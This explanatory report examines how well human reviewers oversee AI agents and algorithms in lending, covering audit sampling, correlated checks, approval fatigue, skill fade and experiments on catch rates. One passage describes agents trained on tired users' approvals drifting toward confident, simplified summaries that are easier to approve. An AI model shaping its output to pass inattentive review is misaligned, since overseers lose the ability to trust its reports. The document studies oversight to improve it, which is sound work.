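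In the food benefits simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, agencies gave flagged cases no further ordinary review, so an error stayed in place if a reviewer mishandled the flag. Mishandled flags hurt the combined design more than unflagged errors did, because staff could still find unflagged errors during ordinary review.

### Samples and delays

A lender that checks completed decisions needs to know how many files to sample. If a fraction p of all files are faulty, the chance that a random sample of n files includes at least one faulty file is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a fault rate of 2 percent, that chance is 64 percent for 50 files and 95 percent for 150. But the auditor must also notice the fault. If the auditor catches a fraction d of the faulty files in the sample, p in the formula becomes p × d. With a catch rate of 70 percent, the chance of finding a fault among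 50 files drops to 51 percent.

Rare faults require much larger samples. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fault, a reviewer must check roughly three divided by the fault rate, or about 3,000 files if one file in a thousand is faulty. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on the time AI saves, applies the same rule in reverse. To show that an AI system errs in no more than 0.85 percent of drafts, someone must check 352 drafts and find no errors.

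Faults also accumulate until someone discovers their cause. Suppose a software update makes the agent misread the expiry dates of customers' permissions in 50 files a day. The problem affects 150 files if the lender finds and fixes it after three days, but 3,000 if the lender only finds it at an audit after 60 working days.

With continuous random review, the average number of faulty decisions up to and including the first one caught is 1 ÷ (r × d). This is about 14 for the invented lender with an agent, and would be about 143 if staff reviewed only 1 percent of files. These averages don't depend on how common the fault is, although a rare fault takes longer to produce that many cases. After catching the first case, the reviewer may still correct one expired permission without realising that the agent is misreading all of them.

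An agent can increase the total number of errors by reusing its own mistakes, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls "contamination". For example, a false entry of "income verified, $5,200" could lead the agent to approve a loan, then a higher credit card limit, then a second loan. The formula counts each of these decisions as a separate fault, so a reviewer who corrects only the first loan leaves the other two faults in place.

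### Two checks that read the same record

If the lender adds a second check that also catches 70 percent of faults, and the two checks fail independently, only 9 percent of faults pass both (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). Independence requires the second check to work as well on the faults the first one missed as it does on faults in general.

Two checks often don't miss faults independently. Suppose that 70 of every 100 faults are visible in the file. The other 30 are hidden, for instance because the application form and the customer database both took an old income figure from the same pay slip. Two checks that read only the file can each find the same 70 faults, so 30 percent get through instead of the 9 percent expected if the checks were independent. Calling the applicant's employer would be more useful than a second check of the file, even if the call revealed only half of the hidden faults, because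 it would reduce the 30 to 15.

Naito objects to using AI to verify AI because someone must then verify the verifier. That objection seems too strict for a simple program that compares a date with a limit, which staff can test thoroughly in advance. The problem is more serious when the agent and its checker are both language models, which may misread a document in the same way.

Human reviewers can also fail together. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes earlier studies in which people checked automated decisions less often when they worked in pairs. In one study, a pair together did not check significantly more decisions than a person working alone.

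### Why the catch rate changes

So far we have assumed that a reviewer catches a fixed 70 percent of errors. In practice, the catch rate depends on how much time the reviewer has, how often errors occur and what the reviewer has already been doing that day.

Naito states the basic constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. At a hypothetical lender where each file takes ten minutes to review, staff need 10,000 minutes for 1,000 files. If management asks them to review 10,000 files in the same total time, they have one minute for each.

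Lijo uses a formula from the theory of searching for hidden objects. The chance of finding an existing fault within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of faults in ten minutes would catch 11 percent in one minute, and 177 faults would pass. That is slightly fewer than the 186 that would pass if the reviewer checked one file in ten properly, because a reviewer finds the most faults in the first minute of a search. But the formula assumes that the search starts at once, and a clerk could easily spend that minute opening the documents. Naito cites evidence that when promotions left patent examiners fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average.

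Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the work keeps growing. In Naito's model, if the load grows by 30 percent a year, doubling a fixed review capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. His argument concerns areas such as patent applications, where anyone can submit work and no mechanical test can establish whether it is correct. A lender has an easier problem because it can limit how many files its agent handles and check many dates automatically. Longer reviews also delay other tasks, an effect that *Queue & AI* (2026) models for the checking of AI drafts.

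A reviewer may have good reason to check less when errors are rare. In Lijo's worked example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it adds 600 minutes of work. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. At any error rate above that, a reviewer who minimises total time lets through errors in 0.85 percent of all drafts. The reviewer therefore catches about 92 percent of errors when a tenth of the drafts are wrong, but only 58 percent when 2 percent are. A more accurate AI saves the reviewer time, but the finished work has no fewer errors until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85 percent and checking stops.

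The reviewer also has to know the true error rate. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, the AI checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, up from none. The test used a single AI model with explicit costs, so it supports the logic of the argument but doesn't show how people behave.

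Signal detection theory, which describes how people separate signals from noise, leads to a similar conclusion. A reviewer has to decide how much evidence is enough to query a file. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the best threshold is the odds that a file is sound, multiplied by the stakes of wrongly querying a sound file and divided by the stakes of missing a fault. At a fault rate of 2 percent, the odds that a file is sound are 49 to 1. At 0.2 percent they are 499 to 1, so with the same stakes the reviewer should demand about ten times stronger evidence. The reviewer will then miss a larger share of the faults, even if they are just as good at telling sound files from faulty ones.

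Experiments on visual search, in which people look for an object among others, support this account. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite studies in which making the target rare raised the miss rate from 10 percent to 30–40 percent. They attribute such changes mainly to a stricter threshold. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to drifting attention instead. If a lender shortened review sessions, that might help a distracted reviewer but would do little for one who has become reluctant to query files.

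It is uncertain how far these results apply to loan files. In several of the studies that Caruso and colleagues discuss, people missed rare targets more often only if they received feedback on their accuracy, probably because the feedback kept showing them that there had been nothing to find. A loan officer may wait months to learn whether an approval was sound, or may never learn.

*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) examined 26,501 decisions that 30 credit officers made in one month on requests to change the terms of business loans. The officers handled an average of 46 requests a day and normally rejected them. After adjusting for each loan's risk, Baer and Schnall found that officers approved fewer requests between 11:00 and 15:00 and after 17:00 than in the early morning, though the difference in the hour from 14:00 was weak. They concluded that tired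 officers defaulted to rejection, and estimated that applying early-morning standards all day would have brought the bank another $509,023 in repayments on that month's cases.

The same tendency could have the opposite effect on an officer who oversees an agent, because the default there is usually to approve the agent's recommendation. But fatigue may not explain the tendency. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* warns that time of day is a poor measure of tiredness, since the mix of cases also changes during the day. Baer and Schnall could adjust only for the risk factors in the bank's records, which did not show when each officer took a break.

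### Bainbridge and skills that fade

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why a reviewer may become less capable as the automated system improves. Bainbridge, a psychologist, studied industrial plants where operators who had once controlled the process by hand now watched a computer do it. Designers often considered operators unreliable and wanted to remove them from the system, but operators were still left with the tasks designers did not know how to automate and had to take over when something went wrong.

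People get worse at skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner when the alarm sounds. Bainbridge argued that people also recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and develop it only by acting on it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Similarly, a lender's clerks who spent ten years calculating income from pay slips know what an odd one looks like, but a new employee who has only approved an agent's summaries may not.

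Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. A loan officer who receives one escalated file from an agent starts without that background and may need to reread documents that the agent has already processed.

Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer had replaced the operator because it made better decisions, she considered checking it in real time an "impossible task" for the operator, who could only judge whether its decisions looked acceptable.

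That argument is strongest for logic errors in complicated decisions. An officer can't easily recalculate a credit score that combines hundreds of variables, but doesn't need to outperform the model to see that a pay slip is fourteen months old. For many errors in records, keeping the officer interested enough to open the document is harder than spotting the error.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. She also warned against deliberately making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Lenders that use seeded faults may face the same risk.

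### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user often has to both get the task done and judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than the user can read them, and repeatedly asks for approval. After enough routine requests, users stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Over time, people who let AI do their analysis also get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning claims, the skills they need for oversight.

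The paper adds a problem that the plants Bainbridge described did not have. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve confident summaries without checking them, training can push agents towards more confident and simpler summaries, which are even easier to approve. This could happen unintentionally whenever a developer treats approval as proof that the work was good.

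Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views, one of which is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. This is probably their least secure reply, because their evidence comes largely from self-reports and from studies of people using AI for other work, such as writing essays. To establish that overseeing agents itself erodes the ability to catch errors, researchers would need to measure the same reviewers' catch rates over months.

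Better explanations and logs help but don't fully solve the problem, because users rarely read explanations in detail and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with one. No interface can fully compensate for a session that is too long either, so organisations have to provide breaks, rotation and regular work without AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise recommends reserving a proportion of decisions for people, partly to maintain their skills.

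The third view is that people will no longer need to oversee agents once developers have aligned them, which means making them reliably pursue what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on future progress, and that training on the approvals of inattentive users may reward the wrong behaviour. Faulty records are a further reason for doubt, because an agent that pursues exactly what the lender intends will still approve the wrong loan if it has an old income figure and no sign that the figure has changed.

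### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) identifies four conditions a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The person must meet all four to a degree that suits the situation, so a well-informed overseer who can't intervene is still ineffective. A lender whose agent approves loans without manual review would have to make sure that its overseer meets all four.

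*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference. A stop button prevents the agent's next approval, but it doesn't withdraw an offer the applicant has already accepted or undo the reading of a bank account after the permission expired. The overseer needs a delay before such actions, or a way to reverse them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists powers such as pausing a workflow, revoking the agent's access to tools and rolling back actions the agent has prepared but not completed.

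*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. An overseer who sees only "income verified" lacks it because they can't see the date of the pay slip, which matters. People also seem to link power with knowledge. In the drone crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker connection between themselves and the crash.

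*Self-control* is the ability to choose an action, carry it out and keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Watching an agent approve thousands of ordinary loans is similar. If the job itself causes the inattention, a lender can't correct it by choosing more conscientious staff.

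*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A sales manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans has a reason not to check approvals closely. According to Sterz and colleagues, accountability can also backfire, because an overseer who must write a report after every override may leave a doubtful output alone. A lender could balance this by occasionally asking for reasons when an officer agrees with the agent.

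Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If a lender assigns nobody to oversee its agent, nobody meets these conditions. The executive who answers for the system may have the power and the right intentions, but knows nothing about the individual file. By the same standard, a lender can't make an employee responsible for a missed fault just by naming them in a policy. The EDPS refers to Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

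### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed, 20 restricted decisions made solely by automation, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input. He found that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, but most of the research he reviewed suggests that people can't do so reliably.

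The policies can then legitimise flawed systems. An agency that doubts an algorithm's accuracy may adopt it anyway because an employee can override it. If the employee can't tell when the algorithm is wrong, the agency has reassured the public without correcting the errors. When something goes wrong, the managers who chose the system and the suppliers who designed it can blame the employee.

Green's main example is a Wisconsin court case about COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. He argues that if the court doubted the score's accuracy, it should have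 demanded a better score or kept this one out of sentencing.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to companies and commentators who say there is a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe. It advises asking what effect the person has and what evidence supports the claim.

Sterz and colleagues read the research less pessimistically. They cite cases where operators caught automated systems' errors, and designs that help people do so. In one design, the system produces a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the system proceeds. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This made the joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks. Green himself mentions a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

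The disagreement is also smaller than the titles suggest. Gaube and colleagues accept that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, but they treat this as a reason to design it properly, with people who monitor overall results as well as individual outputs. Green's criticism doesn't cover monitoring overall results, because he uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement when the algorithm produces a particular decision.

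His evidence also fits some errors better than others. Much of it concerns people judging whether a prediction is right, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A clerk has an easier job when comparing a date with a four-month limit or checking whether two car loans are the same. The argument about legitimacy applies even if the clerk never opens the document.

None of this supports letting an agent act without any oversight, and Green rejects that conclusion. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. A private lender has no equivalent public approval, so its supervisor or its own model validators would have to ask for the evidence, starting with evidence for the catch rate the lender assumes its reviewers achieve.

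## Experiments on which errors people notice

A lender can rarely calculate its staff's catch rate from office records, because nobody knows how many faults they missed. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting a known number of errors. The invented lender's staff caught 70 percent of faulty files, while catch rates in experiments have ranged from about 25 percent to more than 90 percent. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether reviewers have correct information to check the record against.

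### Five credit decisions and four explanations

The largest of these experiments comes from the FCA. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each of them five invented credit card applications. Participants imagined they were the applicant. They saw a profile, which the researchers told them to treat as true, and the lender's message with its decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know. The researchers warned them that the lender's algorithm could make errors, and paid them for each correct answer.

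The algorithm predicted whether a borrower would miss a payment in the next 12 months. Of the five decisions, one approval and one refusal were correct, and the other three were wrongful refusals. One wrongful refusal contained a record fault, in which the lender's message listed a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. The other two contained logic errors. In one, the algorithm refused an applicant solely because she had a debt collection account, although she earned £180,000 and used little of her available credit. In the other, it ignored the £280,000 income of an applicant who had one late payment and was using 80 percent of a £2,000 credit limit.

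The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four explanations. The comparison group saw all six pieces of data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants, but nothing about how the algorithm weighed them. A second group saw only the factors the algorithm used, with the importance and effect of each. A third group saw a combination of the two. The fourth saw the same combination plus the decision rule, for instance that the lender refuses anyone with a recent debt collection account.

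The table gives the share of the comparison group that judged each decision correctly. For the other groups, it gives the difference from that share in percentage points.

| Decision | All data (comparison group) | Factors used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
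| Refusal that relied too much on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant factors | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Average of all five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

More than 90 percent of every group challenged the refusal based on wrong data. Fewer people noticed the logic errors, and those who learned more about the algorithm noticed them less often. The last two groups differed only in whether they saw the decision rule. Showing the rule cut detection of the overreliance error from 71 to 59 percent, and of the ignored factors from 36 to 31 percent. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense.

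Participants were more confident in the groups that were worse at finding errors. In the comparison group, 72 percent felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, and the share was four to six points higher in the other groups. A lender that chose the type of explanation its staff preferred could easily pick one that makes them worse at finding errors.

The figures for logic errors call for some caution because Belton and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if it differed from their own prediction of missed payments. A real lender might reasonably refuse someone with a late payment who uses most of a small credit limit, whatever she earns. Some of the 49 percent who did not challenge that refusal may have thought it was sound.

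Challenging a decision is also easier than finding out what is wrong with it. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports the reasons participants chose from a list. In the comparison group, 69 percent of those who challenged a refusal that was based on wrong data said the lender had entered their information incorrectly, so about 64 percent of the whole group both challenged the decision and identified the cause. About 76 percent of people who saw only the factors used did both. Their explanation had one row, which contained the false entry, while the comparison group's had six. An officer who challenges a refusal without finding the false entry leaves that entry in the file for the next decision.

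### Why the 92 percent does not carry over to an office

Participants had the correct information on screen and could find the false debt by comparing two short lists. A loan officer usually has only the lender's records, any of which may be wrong. In the invented loan file, both income figures came from the same old pay slip, so comparing them would not reveal an error.

Errors were also common in the trial, and participants expected them. Three of the four refusals were wrong, so a participant who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal would have scored 80 percent, almost the same as the comparison group's average. Most participants were more selective, and 94 percent accepted the correct refusal. But even a small tendency to challenge sound decisions matters when faults are rare. Suppose officers review 1,000 refusals, 20 of them based on faulty records, and perform as well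 as the comparison group. They would challenge 18 of the faulty refusals, but might also challenge as many as 59 of the 980 sound ones. After a few weeks of mostly needless challenges, they would probably become more reluctant to query a file, as signal detection theory predicts.

The participants were members of the public who judged five cases as if they were the applicant. They were paid for each right answer and had no other work waiting. Because an applicant knows whether a debt is hers, the trial is better evidence for showing borrowers the data behind a refusal than for relying on an officer to check it. The trial also included no wrongful approvals like the one in the loan file, where the applicant received an offer she could not afford. People may be much less inclined to challenge a decision that gives them what they asked for.

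### Professionals who set most of the advice aside

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran an experiment with professionals who make such decisions. Some of them received advice from an AI system that discriminated by gender and nationality, but the experiment included no false data.

The full paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, shows that two summaries of it are both correct, although they seem to disagree. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early project page from the JRC, states that the human overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) states that they were just as likely to follow an AI system whether or not its developers had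 programmed it to be fair.

The researchers first collected results from 528 people in Italy and Germany. Each person added up numbers for five minutes as a test of work performance. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. They used the results to train two kinds of AI system to predict how well an applicant would do. The generic kind took gender and nationality into account, and it favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair kind left out both.

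The team then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to make 12 choices each between two applicants. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair system and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those with advice which kind of system it came from, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

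Even when the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They followed the fair advice no more often than the discriminatory advice.

Even weak influence changed who was successful. According to Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, but this preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into a bias against women with the generic system. The team's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), is less consistent on this point. In its detailed results, the generic system reduced the overall bias against men, and the reversal appeared among male professionals. In both accounts, Italian applicants did worse when professionals had the generic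 system.

Ignoring the advice also reduced the bankers' returns. Bankers who decided alone got back an average of 109 units for every 100 they lent, which was no better than choosing at random. With the generic system they got back 110, but would have got about 120 by following its recommendations. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers trained the systems on these same applicants' results and did not test them on a separate group.

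Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when following it would lead to better decisions. Other experiments have found automation bias instead. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes a 2021 study in which clinicians chose treatments for invented psychiatric patients. When the software recommended the wrong treatment, clinicians who saw the recommendation did worse than those who had none. Clinicians with more experience of such systems were less likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Experience may also partly explain the JRC result, since 55 percent of its participants often used decision-support software at work.

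In the JRC experiment, as in the FCA trial, people's accounts of their own behaviour were a poor guide to what they did. Professionals who said they relied on the system did not follow it noticeably more often than others. The professionals also rated the generic system as fair as the one without gender and nationality, although the researchers had explained the difference. A bank that asked its loan officers how critically they treat recommendations would learn little about how they use them.

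The JRC result mainly concerns logic errors. Every fact about the applicants was accurate, so a professional could resist the discrimination only by disagreeing with how the system weighed those facts. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They were also unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines. A rule such as "do not use income evidence more than four months old" would give a loan officer a much firmer reason to object than a general instruction to exercise judgement.

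### Less checking, and a judgement formed first

An officer short of time can skip the source documents and read only the summary. In another test of the AI reviewer that checked financial briefs, Lijo limited how many times it could look up a line of a company's published statement. For each limit, Lijo planted an error in each of 25 briefs.

| Lookups allowed | Share of planted errors caught |
|---|---|
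| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

With no lookups, the reviewer caught nothing, because a wrong revenue figure looks like any other number. The first lookup was the most useful, since the model picked the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by chance. Each further lookup added eight or nine points on average. The experiment shows why a loan officer who reads a memo without opening the pay slip cannot catch some faults, however carefully they read. It did not test how people respond to a deadline.

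Barot cites a 2017 study to support the finding that people with very little time to decide follow an algorithm's suggestion closely, which saves them mental effort. If so, a rushed officer fails to look for faults and also becomes more willing to accept a result based on one.

A possible remedy is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the recommendation. Barot discusses a 2021 experiment in which doctors made diagnoses with advice that was all written by people, but that the researchers labelled as coming from either an AI system or a person. The more expert doctors rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but bad advice made their diagnoses worse under either label. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed the advice because they had not yet formed an opinion, rather than because they deferred to a machine. In other studies she reviews, advice had less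 influence when it contradicted an opinion the person already held.

This remedy should help more with logic errors than with record faults. Suppose the loan officer calculates the applicant's debt ratio before opening the software's memo, but takes the wrong income from the customer database. The officer gets 37.7 percent, finds the same figure in the memo and becomes more confident in a wrong result. For the exercise to be useful, the lender would have to require the officer to take the income from the original pay slip and read its date.

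### Errors that consist of something missing

A missing consent may leave no wrong figure for a reviewer to notice. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, suggests that omissions are particularly hard to find because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. In a 2025 experiment with planted errors, however, Biro and others asked physicians to check messages to patients that an AI system had drafted. According to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but they caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

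This is far below the 92 percent in the FCA trial, although the physicians were professionals checking work in their own field. However, they did not have a short, true version of each message beside the draft. Clinicians can do much better in other conditions. *For the record* cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A clinician who was present at the appointment can compare the note with what they remember, much as an applicant can compare a credit report with her own debts. The loan officer has never met most applicants, and so has no such memory to check against. In simulations, careful editing took clinicians an average of 4.5 minutes per note.

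AI reviewers seem to be worse at noticing missing facts than added or altered ones. Fox and colleagues compared pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error, and measured how often an AI reviewer gave the flawed note a lower score. Guessing would give a result of 0.5. Results for eight versions of the reviewer ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

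The AI reviewer did better when it worked through a list of specific checks than when it was asked whether anything was missing. It first listed the facts from the conversation between doctor and patient, then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of complete notes. It still missed most omissions, but the approach is easier to apply to consent, because a lender knows in advance which permissions a loan file needs. For example, "On what date did the applicant last agree to bank access?" is a better instruction to a reviewer than "check the file for problems".

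These results also raise doubts about the catch rates that planners assume. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* uses a simulation that gives reviewers an 80 percent chance of correcting a real error flagged by AI. That may be reasonable, since a flag tells the reviewer where to look, but the simulation does not measure it. The assumption matters about as much as the quality of the AI. If reviewers corrected only 60 percent of flagged errors, AI flags combined with ordinary review would bring 24 jurisdictions to the target error rate. If the AI instead flagged only 60 percent of the errors it could detect, the number would be 25.

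### Stale records, duplicates and missing consent

None of these experiments directly tested a stale record, a duplicate or a missing consent. The closest is the false debt collection entry in the FCA trial, which resembles a mixed file, though the researchers did not specify where the entry came from. The physicians' omissions are somewhat like a consent that nobody obtained. An expired consent is different, because the form is there and only its date shows the problem.

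A controlled trial could test whether loan officers notice all three faults if the evidence were in the file. Researchers could give officers applications that differ only in the date on the pay slip and record who asks for a newer slip. They could list one car loan under two lenders' names and vary how similar the entries look. For consent, they could compare files containing an expired form with files containing no form. Random assignment would show whether a change to the screen, such as displaying each document's date beside the figure taken from it, helps officers find the fault. The measured effect of that change would probably carry over to ordinary work better than the catch rate.

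It is harder to test whether officers notice changes that are not in the file, such as a recent cut in the applicant's hours. A realistic trial would need someone to play the applicant and answer the phone. If officers received only documents, the trial would test their reading but not their phone inquiries, which are also part of a clerk's work.

Rare faults also make realistic trials time-consuming. To estimate a catch rate of around 70 percent to within ten percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, researchers need officers to review about 81 faulty files. If 2 percent of files are faulty, officers must read about 4,050 files, which takes 675 hours at ten minutes each. The FCA trial collected more than 26,000 judgements of wrong decisions by making three in every five decisions wrong, but such a high error rate keeps people more alert than ordinary work does. A lender whose staff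 already review files can avoid most of the extra reviewing time by planting faults among their normal cases over several months.

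## Field studies of staff who can override an algorithm

Field studies show directly how staff use their power to override a system when real customers and their own bonuses are at stake, which experiments with planted errors cannot. Those experiments can show what reviewers notice, whereas most lending studies measure profit, repayment or the accuracy of the final decision, and so give only indirect evidence of how many faults in records staff catch.

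### Green, yellow and red lights in German banks

In Germany, software usually assesses a consumer's loan application before a bank employee decides on it. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, mapped this process for loans of up to about one million euros. They held a roundtable with 13 experts, then interviewed 19 people in 13 interviews. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors, SCHUFA representatives and officials from BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor.

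The software combines the bank's own data, such as income, expenses and account history, with an outside credit score, and shows its recommendation as a traffic light. The front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan on green and should reject it on red. Yellow means the software has not reached a clear result, so the adviser contacts a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the software. The software uses fixed rules set by managers and no machine learning, although some of the staff who worked with it called it AI.

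The invented loan file looks routine, so it would probably get a green light. The analyst, who has the most discretion in the process, would never see the file.

Staff also deal with applicants whose circumstances don't fit the form. One adviser described a man close to retirement who had accepted a severance payment from his employer. His pension would start in ten months and the payment easily covered the gap, but the software recorded only that he had no current income. This was a logic error, since the figures were correct but the rule was wrong for him. A person could see this because the customer had explained his plans. In another case, an employee processed a home loan application by hand for a couple on parental leave.

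In earlier legal research, Crootof, Kaminski and Price listed nine roles for people in automated processes, such as correcting errors or taking the blame. Züger and colleagues add a special case handling role, in which staff recognise that a case is beyond what the software can handle and have the bank's permission to treat it differently. They also extend the "resilience" role, in which a person takes over when a system fails, to cases that a normally working system hands over because of uncertainty.

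Front-desk advisers probably prevent more errors in customer records than analysts do, because they help customers enter their financial details. Customers who apply online have no adviser, and one banker complained that the forms had no free-text field for anything unusual. Züger and colleagues warn that further automation could leave the applicant as the only person who handles the data. An AI agent that can hold a conversation might collect some of the information a fixed form misses, if it asks whether anything has changed.

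The study did not measure error rates, and many interviewees were describing the value of their own profession. They also described a colleague who showed poor judgement by opposing a loan to a sound business because another firm in the same sector had once defaulted. Züger and colleagues found that many employees did not understand how the recommendation system worked. An officer who doesn't know where the software gets its income figure has little reason to check whether it is out of date.

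### A lender that automated everything and then brought officers back

A lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang has tried three ways of deciding loan applications. From 2016 to 2020, its loan officers decided alone. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system evaluated every application without human intervention. The company then had officers make the final decision again, this time with the AI's recommendation. It did so partly because a 24 percent cap on its interest rates prevented the AI from charging risky customers more. It also wanted to reach small businesses that had less usable data.

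Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, examined the third arrangement. One of the company's customer officers helps the applicant fill in the application. The AI analyses it along with more than 20,000 variables from other sources, and recommends whether to approve the loan, and its amount, interest rate and term. The company then randomly assigns the case to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes. The loan officer makes the decision and writes down the reasons.

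The sample contains 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. For each one, Chen and colleagues compared the actual profit with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the AI. Suppose an officer approved a credit limit of 160,000 yuan, the borrower drew 80,000 and the company earned 8,000. If the AI had recommended a limit of 120,000 at the same interest rate, the researchers would assume the borrower would have drawn 60,000 and repaid just as reliably, for a profit of 6,000. The officer's contribution would be 2,000 yuan, or 2.5 percent of the amount lent.

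The officers' average contribution was positive but small, at 0.21 percent of the amount lent. The median was 0.18 percent, and the officers did better than the AI on 57 percent of the loans, according to slides that Chen and colleagues presented in May 2026.

The two versions assume different interest rates for loans the AI had rejected, which make up 61 percent of the sample. Nobody knows what the company would have earned if it had followed the AI's advice and refused those borrowers. The 2026 version assumes that the company would have lent the money to others at the previous month's average rate. It is therefore uncertain whether the officers raised or lowered profit overall.

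The variation between loans is more informative than the average. The officer's changes cost at least 1.8 percent of the amount lent on a quarter of the loans and gained at least 3.6 percent on another quarter. The largest losses were much larger than the largest gains.

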